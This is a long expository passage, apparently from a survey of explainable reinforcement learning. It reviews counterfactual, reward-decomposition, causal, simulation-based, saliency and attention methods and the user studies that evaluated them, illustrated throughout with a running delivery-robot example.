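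In a study of three Pac-Man agents with different aims, participants had to identify the objects that mattered most to each agent. The average score, out of 3, was 0.8 for people who saw only ordinary game images, 1.18 for those who also saw drawings made by an older method, and 1.65 for those who also saw drawings made by a newer one. These explanations did not help people choose the right agent for a given job, and people who saw them were no more satisfied than those who did not. The results exclude nine of the 90 people recruited, seven of them from the group with the newer drawings. One reason for exclusion was not looking at the explanations, so that group may have ended up with more diligent people.

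### Reading a nearby branch of a tree

A decision tree makes these changes much easier to find. One can follow the path to the agent's action, find the nearest leaf with a different action, and report which answers to the tree's questions would have to change. The result is exact if the tree is itself the agent's policy.

If the tree is only a surrogate, the statement can be wrong about the agent. For the wet trip, the robot tree with battery thresholds of 8 and 20 gives two counterfactuals. "Had the customer been 2 blocks nearer" is correct. "Had it held 10 more units" is true but overstates the change needed, since 6 more would be enough. The tree doesn't test for rain, so it can't give the third counterfactual.

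Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021), in *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, used a tree in a different way to teach people curling, a sport in which players slide stones across ice towards a target. Their program plans a shot by simulating how the game might continue. To explain the shot, the method follows these steps:

1. Simulate 10,000 slightly different versions of the shot, as a player's aim might produce.
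2. Describe each by yes-or-no features taken from curling manuals, such as whether the stone stops behind another one.
3. Find the feature that best separates the shots with a good chance of winning from those with a poor chance.
4. Show a version that differs from the planned shot on that feature but matches it on as many others as possible, and state how much the chance of winning drops.
5. Keep only the versions that match the planned shot on that feature, then repeat with the next feature.

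These change the result of the shot and show a lower chance of winning. They don't identify a situation in which the program would choose another shot, so they are not quite counterfactual states as defined above.

The 122 participants, most of whom knew little about curling, all saw the same planned shot, which hid a stone behind another to protect it. The first group saw only the shot, the second also saw explanations based on the features that were worst at separating good shots from bad, and the third also saw explanations from the full method. Everyone then judged pairs of shots in four new positions. Average scores out of 4 were 1.68 for the first group, 1.61 for the second and 2.83 for the third. Of the optional written reasons, 73% in the third group mentioned protecting stones, compared with 38% and 25% in the other two.

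The comparison with poor explanations rules out the possibility that extra information of any kind would have helped. But Silva and colleagues picked the training position by hand, and all four test positions involved hiding a stone. So the study shows only that people can learn one idea from one well-chosen example, which is less than learning the program's strategy.

### Running a world model backwards

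Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what situation will follow an action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order to predict what situation came before. A user names the action they expected, which implies the situation that should have followed it. The reverse model then generates an image of the earlier situation that would have led to that result.

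For the delivery robot, the answer depends on which result we trace back from. If it starts the wet trip with 10 units of charge, it breaks down. Tracing back from that breakdown only leads to 10 units again, so it is more useful to trace back from a successful return with an empty battery, which gives 16 units.

Singh and colleagues tested the images with 70 people, who watched a simulated agent fail to make coffee in a game world with odd recipes, some using lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the kitchen, and participants had to say what was wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected.

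| What the researchers did | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The people with generated images took no longer and reported less mental effort.

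The improvement is large, but the set-up favoured the method. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so the generated images mostly showed that kitchen and participants could look for what differed. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked equally well, but no group received one. Singh and colleagues also report no test of whether the agent would have chosen the expected action in the generated situations. They suggest that users could control an agent by changing its surroundings to match the image, but this would work only if the agent took the expected action in those surroundings.

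Sometimes the change that would alter the action is to the agent's goals or beliefs rather than its surroundings. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a passenger in a self-driving taxi who wonders why it is taking a long route. The taxi is going to collect someone else, which no change to the streets would reveal. In Stein's (2021) *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, a robot explains its choices through its beliefs about parts of a building it hasn't seen. For example, it would have taken the other corridor if it had thought that corridor was more likely to lead to the goal. The method works out the change using only the few beliefs that matter most and includes those in the explanation, so the explanation is short but doesn't depend on changes the listener isn't told about.

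Stein also tested whether the explanations could be used to correct bad choices. In simulated buildings, robots trained with the method travelled 9.1% less on average than a robot that used no learning. After corrections based on the explanations, they travelled 12.7% less.

### When one case sounds like a rule

Someone who hears "had it been dry, the robot would have gone" may conclude that it never goes out in the rain, or that it always goes when it is dry. Both conclusions are false, since the robot makes many trips in the rain without charging first and charges in 25 of the 100 dry states. The statement is correct, so checking it against the policy wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

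Giving a range instead of a single case may help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested both kinds of explanation with a model that estimates house prices. Compared with no explanation, only those that gave a range significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. Estimating a house price involves no sequence of decisions, so the result may not carry over to agents. For the robot, the equivalent would be "on this trip, it goes if it has 16 units or more and charges if it has fewer". That shows where the decision changes, but a listener could still assume that 16 is the threshold for every trip.

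A better explanation of the robot's decision is that the round trip needed 16 units of battery and the robot had only 10. All three counterfactuals follow from this, and a listener who knows how much battery each block uses can also work out the answer for any other trip. But we can give this explanation only because we know the robot's rule. When nobody can read the policy, adding a second tested case can at least rule out the most likely misunderstanding. For example, "Had it been dry, the robot would have gone" is much less misleading if we add "and in the same rain, it would have gone to a customer 2 blocks away".

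## Comparing the consequences of alternative actions

Someone who asks why the delivery robot charged before its wet trip may want to know what would have been wrong with leaving at once, in that rain and with those 10 units of battery, rather than hear about dry days or nearer customers. To answer, one keeps the situation as it was, changes the action and compares the results. Leaving at once would have stranded the robot on its way home.

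These methods describe consequences as either events or rewards. Saulières counted 16 works that explain an action by the situations the agent can expect to reach and 10 that explain it by the rewards the agent can expect to collect.

### Splitting the action value by type of reward

On the wet trip, going is worth −10 and charging is worth 9. These totals show which action is better but hide the reason, because each one mixes several rewards. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. The designers sort the rewards into types that people can recognize, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type. An action's total value is the sum of its parts:

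| | Delivery | Charging | Running flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Go | 10 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | +20 | +19 |

The bottom row is a "reward difference explanation". *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula as Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), where each Q is a list with one entry per type of reward. The delivery reward cancels out because the parcel arrives either way. The remaining difference is that charging loses 1 point and avoids a penalty of 20.

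The list becomes long if there are many types of reward. A "minimal sufficient explanation" shortens it by keeping the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, avoiding the breakdown outweighs them by itself.

These parts add up to the numbers that the agent uses to choose, so the explanation can't diverge from the decision the way a surrogate's can. However, the designers have to pick the types of reward before training. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the agent's network has a separate output for each type, and on a simulated highway it learned about as well as an ordinary agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the parts as bars and tests them on people together with saliency maps.

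The table doesn't show when each reward arrives. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) therefore splits the expected reward by time instead of by type. For "go", this would show 10 points after four blocks and −20 after five.

A customer also doesn't know whether 20 points is a lot, but can understand "It would have broken down one block into the journey home" without knowing how points are scaled.

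### Simulating the user's alternative

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe answers of this kind. They objected that Hayes and Shah's templates report when an agent acts but give no motive for it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train classifiers that translate raw situations and actions into concepts and outcomes people know, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap".
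2. Turn the user's question into an alternative policy. The method adds a bonus to the agent's action values wherever the user's suggestion applies, so that Q_alternative = Q_learned + Q_bonus.
3. Simulate the learned policy and the alternative from the same starting point.
4. Translate both runs into the familiar concepts and report how they differ.

In one example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. To simulate the alternative, the agent is given a bonus for following the user's suggestion. The bonus shrinks with distance d from the current situation, in proportion to e^(−(d/σ)²), where σ sets how far the suggestion extends. The simulated agent therefore follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own strategy, which is more realistic than making it follow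 the user's plan to the end.

The answer depends on what counts as a difference. Van der Waa and colleagues' shorter version lists only the outcomes unique to the agent's own plan. For the delivery robot, those are a charge and a safe return. The breakdown belongs to the other plan, so the shorter version would leave out what was wrong with going. Their longer version lists the outcomes unique to either plan, so it would include the breakdown.

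When chance affects the outcome, the method can follow the most likely event at each step. An action that causes a crash one time in ten would then look safe. Someone asking about a risky alternative therefore needs to see many simulated runs, or at least the odds.

The researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to favour explanations that covered the whole strategy rather than the next action, and that gave plenty of information. This seems to conflict with Miller's finding that people settle for one or two causes. But the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, as van der Waa and colleagues point out, so explaining only that move added little. The study measured only preferences, so the longer explanations may not have taught people more.

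### Chains of causes

A causal graph can show how an action leads to its outcomes, which a list of outcomes doesn't. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph in which arrows run from each action through the things it affects to the agent's rewards. In the graph for the strategy game StarCraft II, building barracks leads to more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. People draw the arrows, and the system learns from the agent's experience how strong each effect is.

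The full chain can be long, so an answer includes only its first and last links. When a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the system replies that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The goal can't explain this choice, because barracks lead to the same goal in the graph. The answer is based on a more useful comparison, which the published wording omits, that the agent had one depot when the model's ideal was three.

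Even so, the explanations helped. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups. Participants watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
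| None | 8.53 |

The plain causal chain did significantly better than the bottom two. The gain was moderate, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), analysed 240 explanations that 30 people had written about StarCraft agents. The explanations often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For the delivery robot, charging enables the round trip, and the trip earns the reward.

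The researchers later added these later, or "distal", actions to the explanations, using a neural network to predict them from the agent's past behaviour. A causal graph describes the world, so a chain taken from it shows why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The new method therefore takes its reasons from a small surrogate decision tree and uses the graph to discard any that have no causal connection to the action. The tree predicted the agent's choices 97% of the time in StarCraft but only 68% for a walking robot, so its reasons are more reliable in some tasks than in others.

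Ninety people tried all three kinds of explanation, each in a different game scenario:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat an enemy | 38% | about 50% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Distal explanations led to more correct answers than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly more than causal chains only in the third. In that scenario, participants had to choose their own next move to support the agent, while in the other two they only predicted what it would do. This may be why hearing what the agent was preparing for helped so much in the third.

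Both methods need a causal graph, and the researchers drew theirs by hand. If a graph for the delivery robot left out the arrow from rain to battery use, the resulting explanation would show the robot getting home safely from the wet trip without charging. *CausalXRL* (2026) lets users step through a strategy game and inspect trained causal models. Its evaluation involved eight gamers who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play, so it doesn't show whether lay people could follow such models.

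### Tracing the influence of each reward

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* needs no causal graph and leaves the agent's own design alone. While the agent trains, a set of extra models called influence predictors learns from the same experience. Each covers one source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase the robot might fall down, and learns this quantity:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

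Here r is the reward from that source alone and s′ is the next situation. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so U measures how strongly a source affects a given place, whether the effect is good or bad. A path beside the stairs gets a high score for danger even if the agent would never step off the edge.

When a user asks "why not up?", the system simulates the agent's own route and one that starts with the user's move. It averages each influence along each route and describes the largest differences in a sentence, for example that going up brings a fear of falling down the stairs and going down "feels safer". The words for feelings are decorative, since the models measured only that one route passes closer to a source of penalties.

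The researchers tested this on 81 people with a simple game in which an agent heads for a green square and avoids certain coloured shapes. Participants had to guess whether the agent would go up or down. In the first round, the software chose which shape was dangerous only after each guess, so that the guess was always wrong. The other two rounds tested what participants had learned.

| Explanation after each round | Both later guesses correct | Found it useful |
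|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Average action value of each route | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map of action values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | not applicable |

For the guesses, only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The alternatives were also weak. One gave averages of 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, which nobody could use on a new map. The experiential sentence named the dangerous shape, the one fact people needed. A note reading "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well.

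To check whether the explanations were faithful, the researchers combined the influence predictors and compared the resulting choice with the agent's. Adding up the influences matched the agent's choice in 72% of cases, and a trained classifier matched it in 76%. Agreement rose to 83% when at least one influence was strong, and above 90% when the threshold for a strong influence was stricter. The explanations are therefore most reliable when a reward is near, and less reliable at other times, when users may still want to know why the agent made an odd turn.

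### Rewinding the traffic

On a road, the result of an action also depends on what everyone else does. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA for such cases. It rewinds a recording to before the action in question and simulates 100 ways the traffic might have continued. In some of these the car takes the action, and in others it doesn't. CEMA then makes two comparisons:

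- **Purpose:** it subtracts the average rewards in the runs without the action from those in the runs with it. The types of reward include travel time, collisions and sharp acceleration, and the largest difference becomes the stated aim.
- **Outside causes:** it fits a simple statistical model that predicts, from what the other vehicles do, whether the car will take the action. The features with the most weight become the stated causes.

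In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA explains that changing lanes shortens the journey. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other vehicle will be slower, and then that the other vehicle is about to turn right. A program with a fixed grammar writes the sentences, and the researchers translated the passengers' questions into code by hand.

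Comparing purposes needs care because the agent normally picks an action for a reason. Suppose the delivery robot's day is rewound to before the weather is settled. In the dry runs it goes and earns 10, and in the wet runs it charges and earns 9. Charging then seems to lose a point for no benefit, because no run shows the robot leaving in the rain. When comparing purposes, CEMA rewinds only to just before the action, so every run starts from the same situation. But a robot that always made the best choice would then charge in all 100 runs, so someone would have to make it go in some runs to provide a comparison. The car is less likely to have this problem because its planning software tries different manoeuvres as it searches for a good one.

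In a survey of 200 people, CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 out of 5. The best-rated explanations by other lay people scored 0.16 lower, a difference that was not significant. People who filled in a trust questionnaire after reading a mixture of CEMA's and human explanations reported slightly more trust than those who filled it in before. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do, so the extra trust may not have been deserved.

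### A language model that questions a simulator

CEMA runs a fixed set of simulations. AXIS, from Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, lets a language model decide what to try. The model receives the user's question and a description of the traffic, and it can send a simulator four commands:

| Command | What the simulator does |
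|---|---|
| whatif | Makes a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out of the scene |
| add | Puts in a new vehicle with its own destination |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

After each result, the model drafts an explanation and chooses another command. It can stop when it has enough information and must stop after ten rounds. It then writes the final answer using all the information it has gathered. In the delivery robot example, the "whatif" command could send the robot out with 10 units in the rain and show the breakdown.

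The evaluation of AXIS used ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five involved sensible drivers, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations both with AXIS and from the traffic data alone. In the scenario where a vehicle cuts in, GPT-4.1 without AXIS incorrectly stated that this vehicle had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, it correctly explained that the car changed lanes to avoid being held up.

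Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. It compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. In each cell below, the first figure is without AXIS and the second is with it.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
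| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model, and goal prediction rose by at least 23% for four of the five. Next-action prediction improved for two models and fell for three. The judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions with no explanation, and did slightly worse with DeepSeek-R1's explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' longer answers confused the judge.

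The gains in correctness are probably overstated. AXIS produces a draft in every round, and the results use the draft the judge rated best for correctness and appeal, while the method without AXIS got one attempt. A real user would receive the last draft, with no judge to choose a better one. This problem affects the gains in goal prediction less, but those are based on few cases. The percentages are consistent with a total of 22 questions, which would make GPT-4.1's improvement three more correct answers.

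A judge of this kind may also use different criteria than a lay reader would. Claude 3.5 often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which most passengers would gladly skip.

The models did worst in situations where people might most need an explanation. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored it, and they never had the simulator make a vehicle break the rules. Although their instructions mentioned that vehicles might be hidden, they either missed the hidden ones or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. Stronger models released since may choose better queries, but any model can learn from a simulator only through the queries it makes.

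### What would happen and what the agent expected

Answers from a simulation are only as good as the simulator. CEMA's stated causes barely changed when the researchers made its predictions of other drivers much vaguer, which is encouraging. But CEMA and AXIS were both tested in simulated traffic, so their models weren't missing anything from the world they were tested in. If the delivery robot's simulator left out road closures, it would miss the breakdowns they cause.

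Even a perfect simulator may not explain an agent's choice, because it shows what an action would lead to, while the agent relied on learned estimates that may be wrong. Suppose a robot trained only in wet weather treats every trip as a wet one. On a dry day, with 10 units of charge and a customer 4 blocks away, it recharges. A simulation shows that it would have got home anyway, so recharging seems pointless. The robot's action values show that it recharged because it expected its battery to run out. Depot staff need the simulation to see that the robot made a mistake and the action values to see what to fix.

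In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) found that a blackjack agent they had trained on a small, fixed set of past games stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Simulating the game forward would not reveal this reason, because the simulation gives the true odds rather than the agent's estimate.

They also prove that one can't, in general, work out afterwards what an agent expected from its action values. Different futures can add up to the same number. A value of 9 could mean a delivery and a charge (10 − 1), or a much larger reward followed by a breakdown (29 − 20). Their solution is to record the expectations during training in a "belief map", H(s, a), which estimates how often the agent will visit each later situation if it takes action a in situation s. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it updates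 the map by the same rule:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, the 1 adds a visit to the current situation, and a′ is the action with the highest value in the next situation. If the expected visits and action values both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results always gives exactly the agent's action value. Subtracting one action's map of expected visits from another's shows how the agent expected their outcomes to differ.

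The guarantee holds only for agents that keep their values in a table. With neural networks, the map is an approximation, and Yau and colleagues warn that an inaccurate map could lead people to blame the wrong party after an accident. Like reward decomposition, the method has to be in place before training starts.

Even a full account of what an agent expected doesn't show which outcomes it intended. Charging gets the robot home, but it also makes the parcel late. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test, in which an agent intended an outcome if the alternative action would have been just as good had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. If going without charging were also certain to get the robot home, it would be worth 10 and charging would have no advantage, so the robot charged in order to get home. The delay was a side effect, because charging would still be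 better if going without it were also certain to make the parcel late, since the robot would still break down. The test uses the agent's own model of the world, so the robot trained in the rain also charged in order to get home, even on a dry day when it would have got there anyway.

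## Attention and saliency maps

Many agents base their actions on a picture or a long text rather than a short list of facts like the delivery robot's. A common way to explain one of their decisions is to colour the parts of the picture, or highlight the words, that mattered most.

The colours can represent either attention weights or saliency scores. Attention weights are numbers that some networks calculate as they run, so researchers can read them off directly. Saliency scores usually come from an experiment on a trained network, in which researchers change one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Some saliency maps instead use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each part would affect the output.

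### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play video games. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a point on the current frame and blur the area around it. The altered frame is I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance.
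2. Give the network the altered frame and leave all earlier frames as they were.
3. Score the point by S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where π is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions.
4. Repeat for points five pixels apart and colour the frame according to the scores.

The method blurs an area of the image because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to. A second map, in another colour, shows which areas affect the agent's estimate of its future reward.

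One of their agents beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But the saliency map showed that, as the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle had an effect, while blurring the ball made almost no difference. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always behaves the same way. This is plausible, but the blur affects only the current frame and the agent has a memory, so it may still have been using the ball's position from a moment earlier.

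### SARFA and the marks it removes

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show how saliency maps can mark the wrong pieces. The chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worth much less, so older methods mark it as important. They can also mark a black pawn on c6. Removing this pawn improves a different bishop move but doesn't affect the value of the move Stockfish chose.

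Their own method, SARFA, tries to remove both kinds of mark. It starts by turning action values into shares:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here â is the chosen action, and the sum covers all the actions. If s′ is the situation after the disturbance, the drop in the chosen action's share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). A change that lowers every action value equally leaves the shares unchanged, so Δp is zero, which solves the problem with the white queen.

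For the pawn, SARFA calculates the shares again without the chosen action and measures how far the disturbance shifts them. The measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing shifts. SARFA then sets K = 1/(1 + D) and combines the two parts:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players, with or without a map. They compared SARFA with the blurring method and with a method by Iyer and colleagues that measures only how much the chosen action's value changes.

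| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

The two older kinds of map were worse than no map. SARFA maps helped, but they highlight the pieces involved in the best move, which is a strong hint to someone looking for that move. The players did not have to work out what the program was trying to do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested people on that kind of task, and those who saw SARFA maps did no better than chance.

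### A map of the wet trip

We can disturb the delivery robot's inputs in the same way. On the wet trip of 4 blocks with 10 units of battery, each of these changes has exactly the same effect:

| Change | Value of "charge" | Value of "go" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | −10 | 19 |
| Rain stops | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Battery filled to 20 units | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Distance halved to 2 blocks | 9 | 10 | −1 |

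A saliency map would therefore mark rain, battery and distance equally. A customer who saw it would not learn whether rain counted for or against charging, that the round trip needed 16 units, or that the robot was trying to get home.

A reckless robot could produce the same map. Suppose it charges only if it is raining, the customer is more than 2 blocks away and the battery isn't full. On this trip, changing any of the three facts would make it go, as it would with the sensible robot. But on a dry day it would set off for a customer 5 blocks away with 4 units of battery and break down before it got there. Marking the inputs to one decision doesn't show the robot's strategy, because very different strategies can depend on the same inputs.

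The map also depends on the size of the disturbance. If we added only 1 unit of battery or moved the customer only 1 block nearer, the gap would stay at 19. The map would then mark only the rain, and the customer might conclude that the robot charges whenever it rains.

SARFA gives all three facts the same score, 0.84. If the robot could also hand the parcel to a van driver, which is worth 5 whatever the weather, each score would fall to 0.12, almost hiding the facts. Yet the robot would still charge on the wet trip, and each of the three changes would still make it go. SARFA lowers a fact's score if changing the fact alters how the rejected actions compare with each other. All three facts matter because they change the value of going, so changing any of them would also alter how going compares with the van handover.

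If someone asks why the robot didn't leave at once, the answer is those three facts. Similarly, the pawn on c6 may be irrelevant to why the chosen move works, but it is a good reason not to make the other bishop move. SARFA is designed to answer a plain "why this action?", but people often have a particular alternative in mind.

### Strategies that researchers read into the marks

A saliency map doesn't state a strategy, so viewers have to supply one. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had made about game-playing agents in 11 papers, using saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the marked areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 they also explained its behaviour, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three claims. Some claims could hardly be tested. For example, one was that an agent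 had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game instead of blurring its pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and good agents often open a tunnel through it. Maps mark the tunnel strongly, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the marks should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the marks became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when the bricks moved right. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen, but the map doesn't show that the agent understands tunnels in general.

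In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, by varying amounts, but the marks on the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the display affected the agent, but showed almost nothing about how.

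The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. It came from the researchers' own viewing of the maps, which seemed to mark nearby enemies more strongly than distant ones. When they measured 1,000 frames, they found at most a weak relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was marked, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

These tests show that a convincing reading of a map can be wrong. They covered one type of agent in two games, so they can't establish how many of the 46 claims are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses, then stating each hypothesis precisely enough to test.

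### The dispute over attention

Language models and many other networks use attention to decide how to combine information from different parts of a text. For each word or part of a word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. As Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out, the weight that a query q gives to word t is:

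α(t) = exp(q·k(t)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(u)/√d)

Here k(t) is the key of word t, d is the length of the lists, and the sum covers every word u. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the words' values. The words with the largest weights may seem to be the reasons for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it is a mistake to treat attention weights as explanations. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found little sign of either in networks that classify texts and answer questions. On movie reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste".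 The researchers moved the weight to "was" and got virtually the same prediction, so the two sets of weights can't both show which word was responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about correlations but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

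They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.91 out of 1 with the ordinary weights, 0.86 when every word had equal weight, and 0.70 with the weights from the specially trained network. The ordinary weights evidently captured something real about which words matter. But on three of their six tasks, forcing the original network to weight all words equally barely reduced its performance, so attention can hardly explain its predictions on those tasks.

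Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Highlighted words may still offer a plausible account, but anyone looking for the one true reason behind a prediction should be cautious. Since an auditor needs a faithful explanation, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede most of Jain and Wallace's argument in that case.

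Later work has mostly supported this caution. Lopardo and colleagues proved, for a simple network with one layer of attention, that attention weights and methods that disturb the input measure different things. Since attention weights are never negative, they also can't show that a word counted against the result. But they note that attention can be informative in some tasks, particularly those involving grammar. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which combining the weights with gradients identified the words that mattered to a decision better than the weights alone.

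Attention maps are also harder to interpret in larger networks. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) found that by the middle layers of a language model, the numbers at each word's position had become a mixture of several words. A line drawn between two words in a deep layer may therefore not connect those words at all. When the researchers shuffled the words' internal representations or added noise, the attention maps still seemed to follow the structure of language. The researchers judged this by eye, but it is worrying because lay people would also judge the maps by eye.

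Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether attention controls what language models do. They made four small models pay more attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". Where they checked, this attention rose by 16% to 24%. Two models got no better at predicting text, one appeared to get worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the fourth. The researchers concluded that average attention is "largely descriptive". They changed attention to only one class of words, and the largest model had about 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for every use of attention or much larger models.

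That largest model has 28 layers with 24 sets of attention weights each, or 672 sets for every word or part of a word it processes. A language-model agent may process thousands of words before it sends one email. Someone has to decide which weights to show or how to average them, and a layperson who sees only the highlighted text can't tell how much the highlighting depends on that decision.

### Finding a reliance on the wrong thing

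Saliency maps are useful for checking whether an agent relies on something it should ignore. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by adding small marks to the top of the screen in three games. The marks showed the move an expert player would make for some agents and were random for others. All the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents were relying on the marks.

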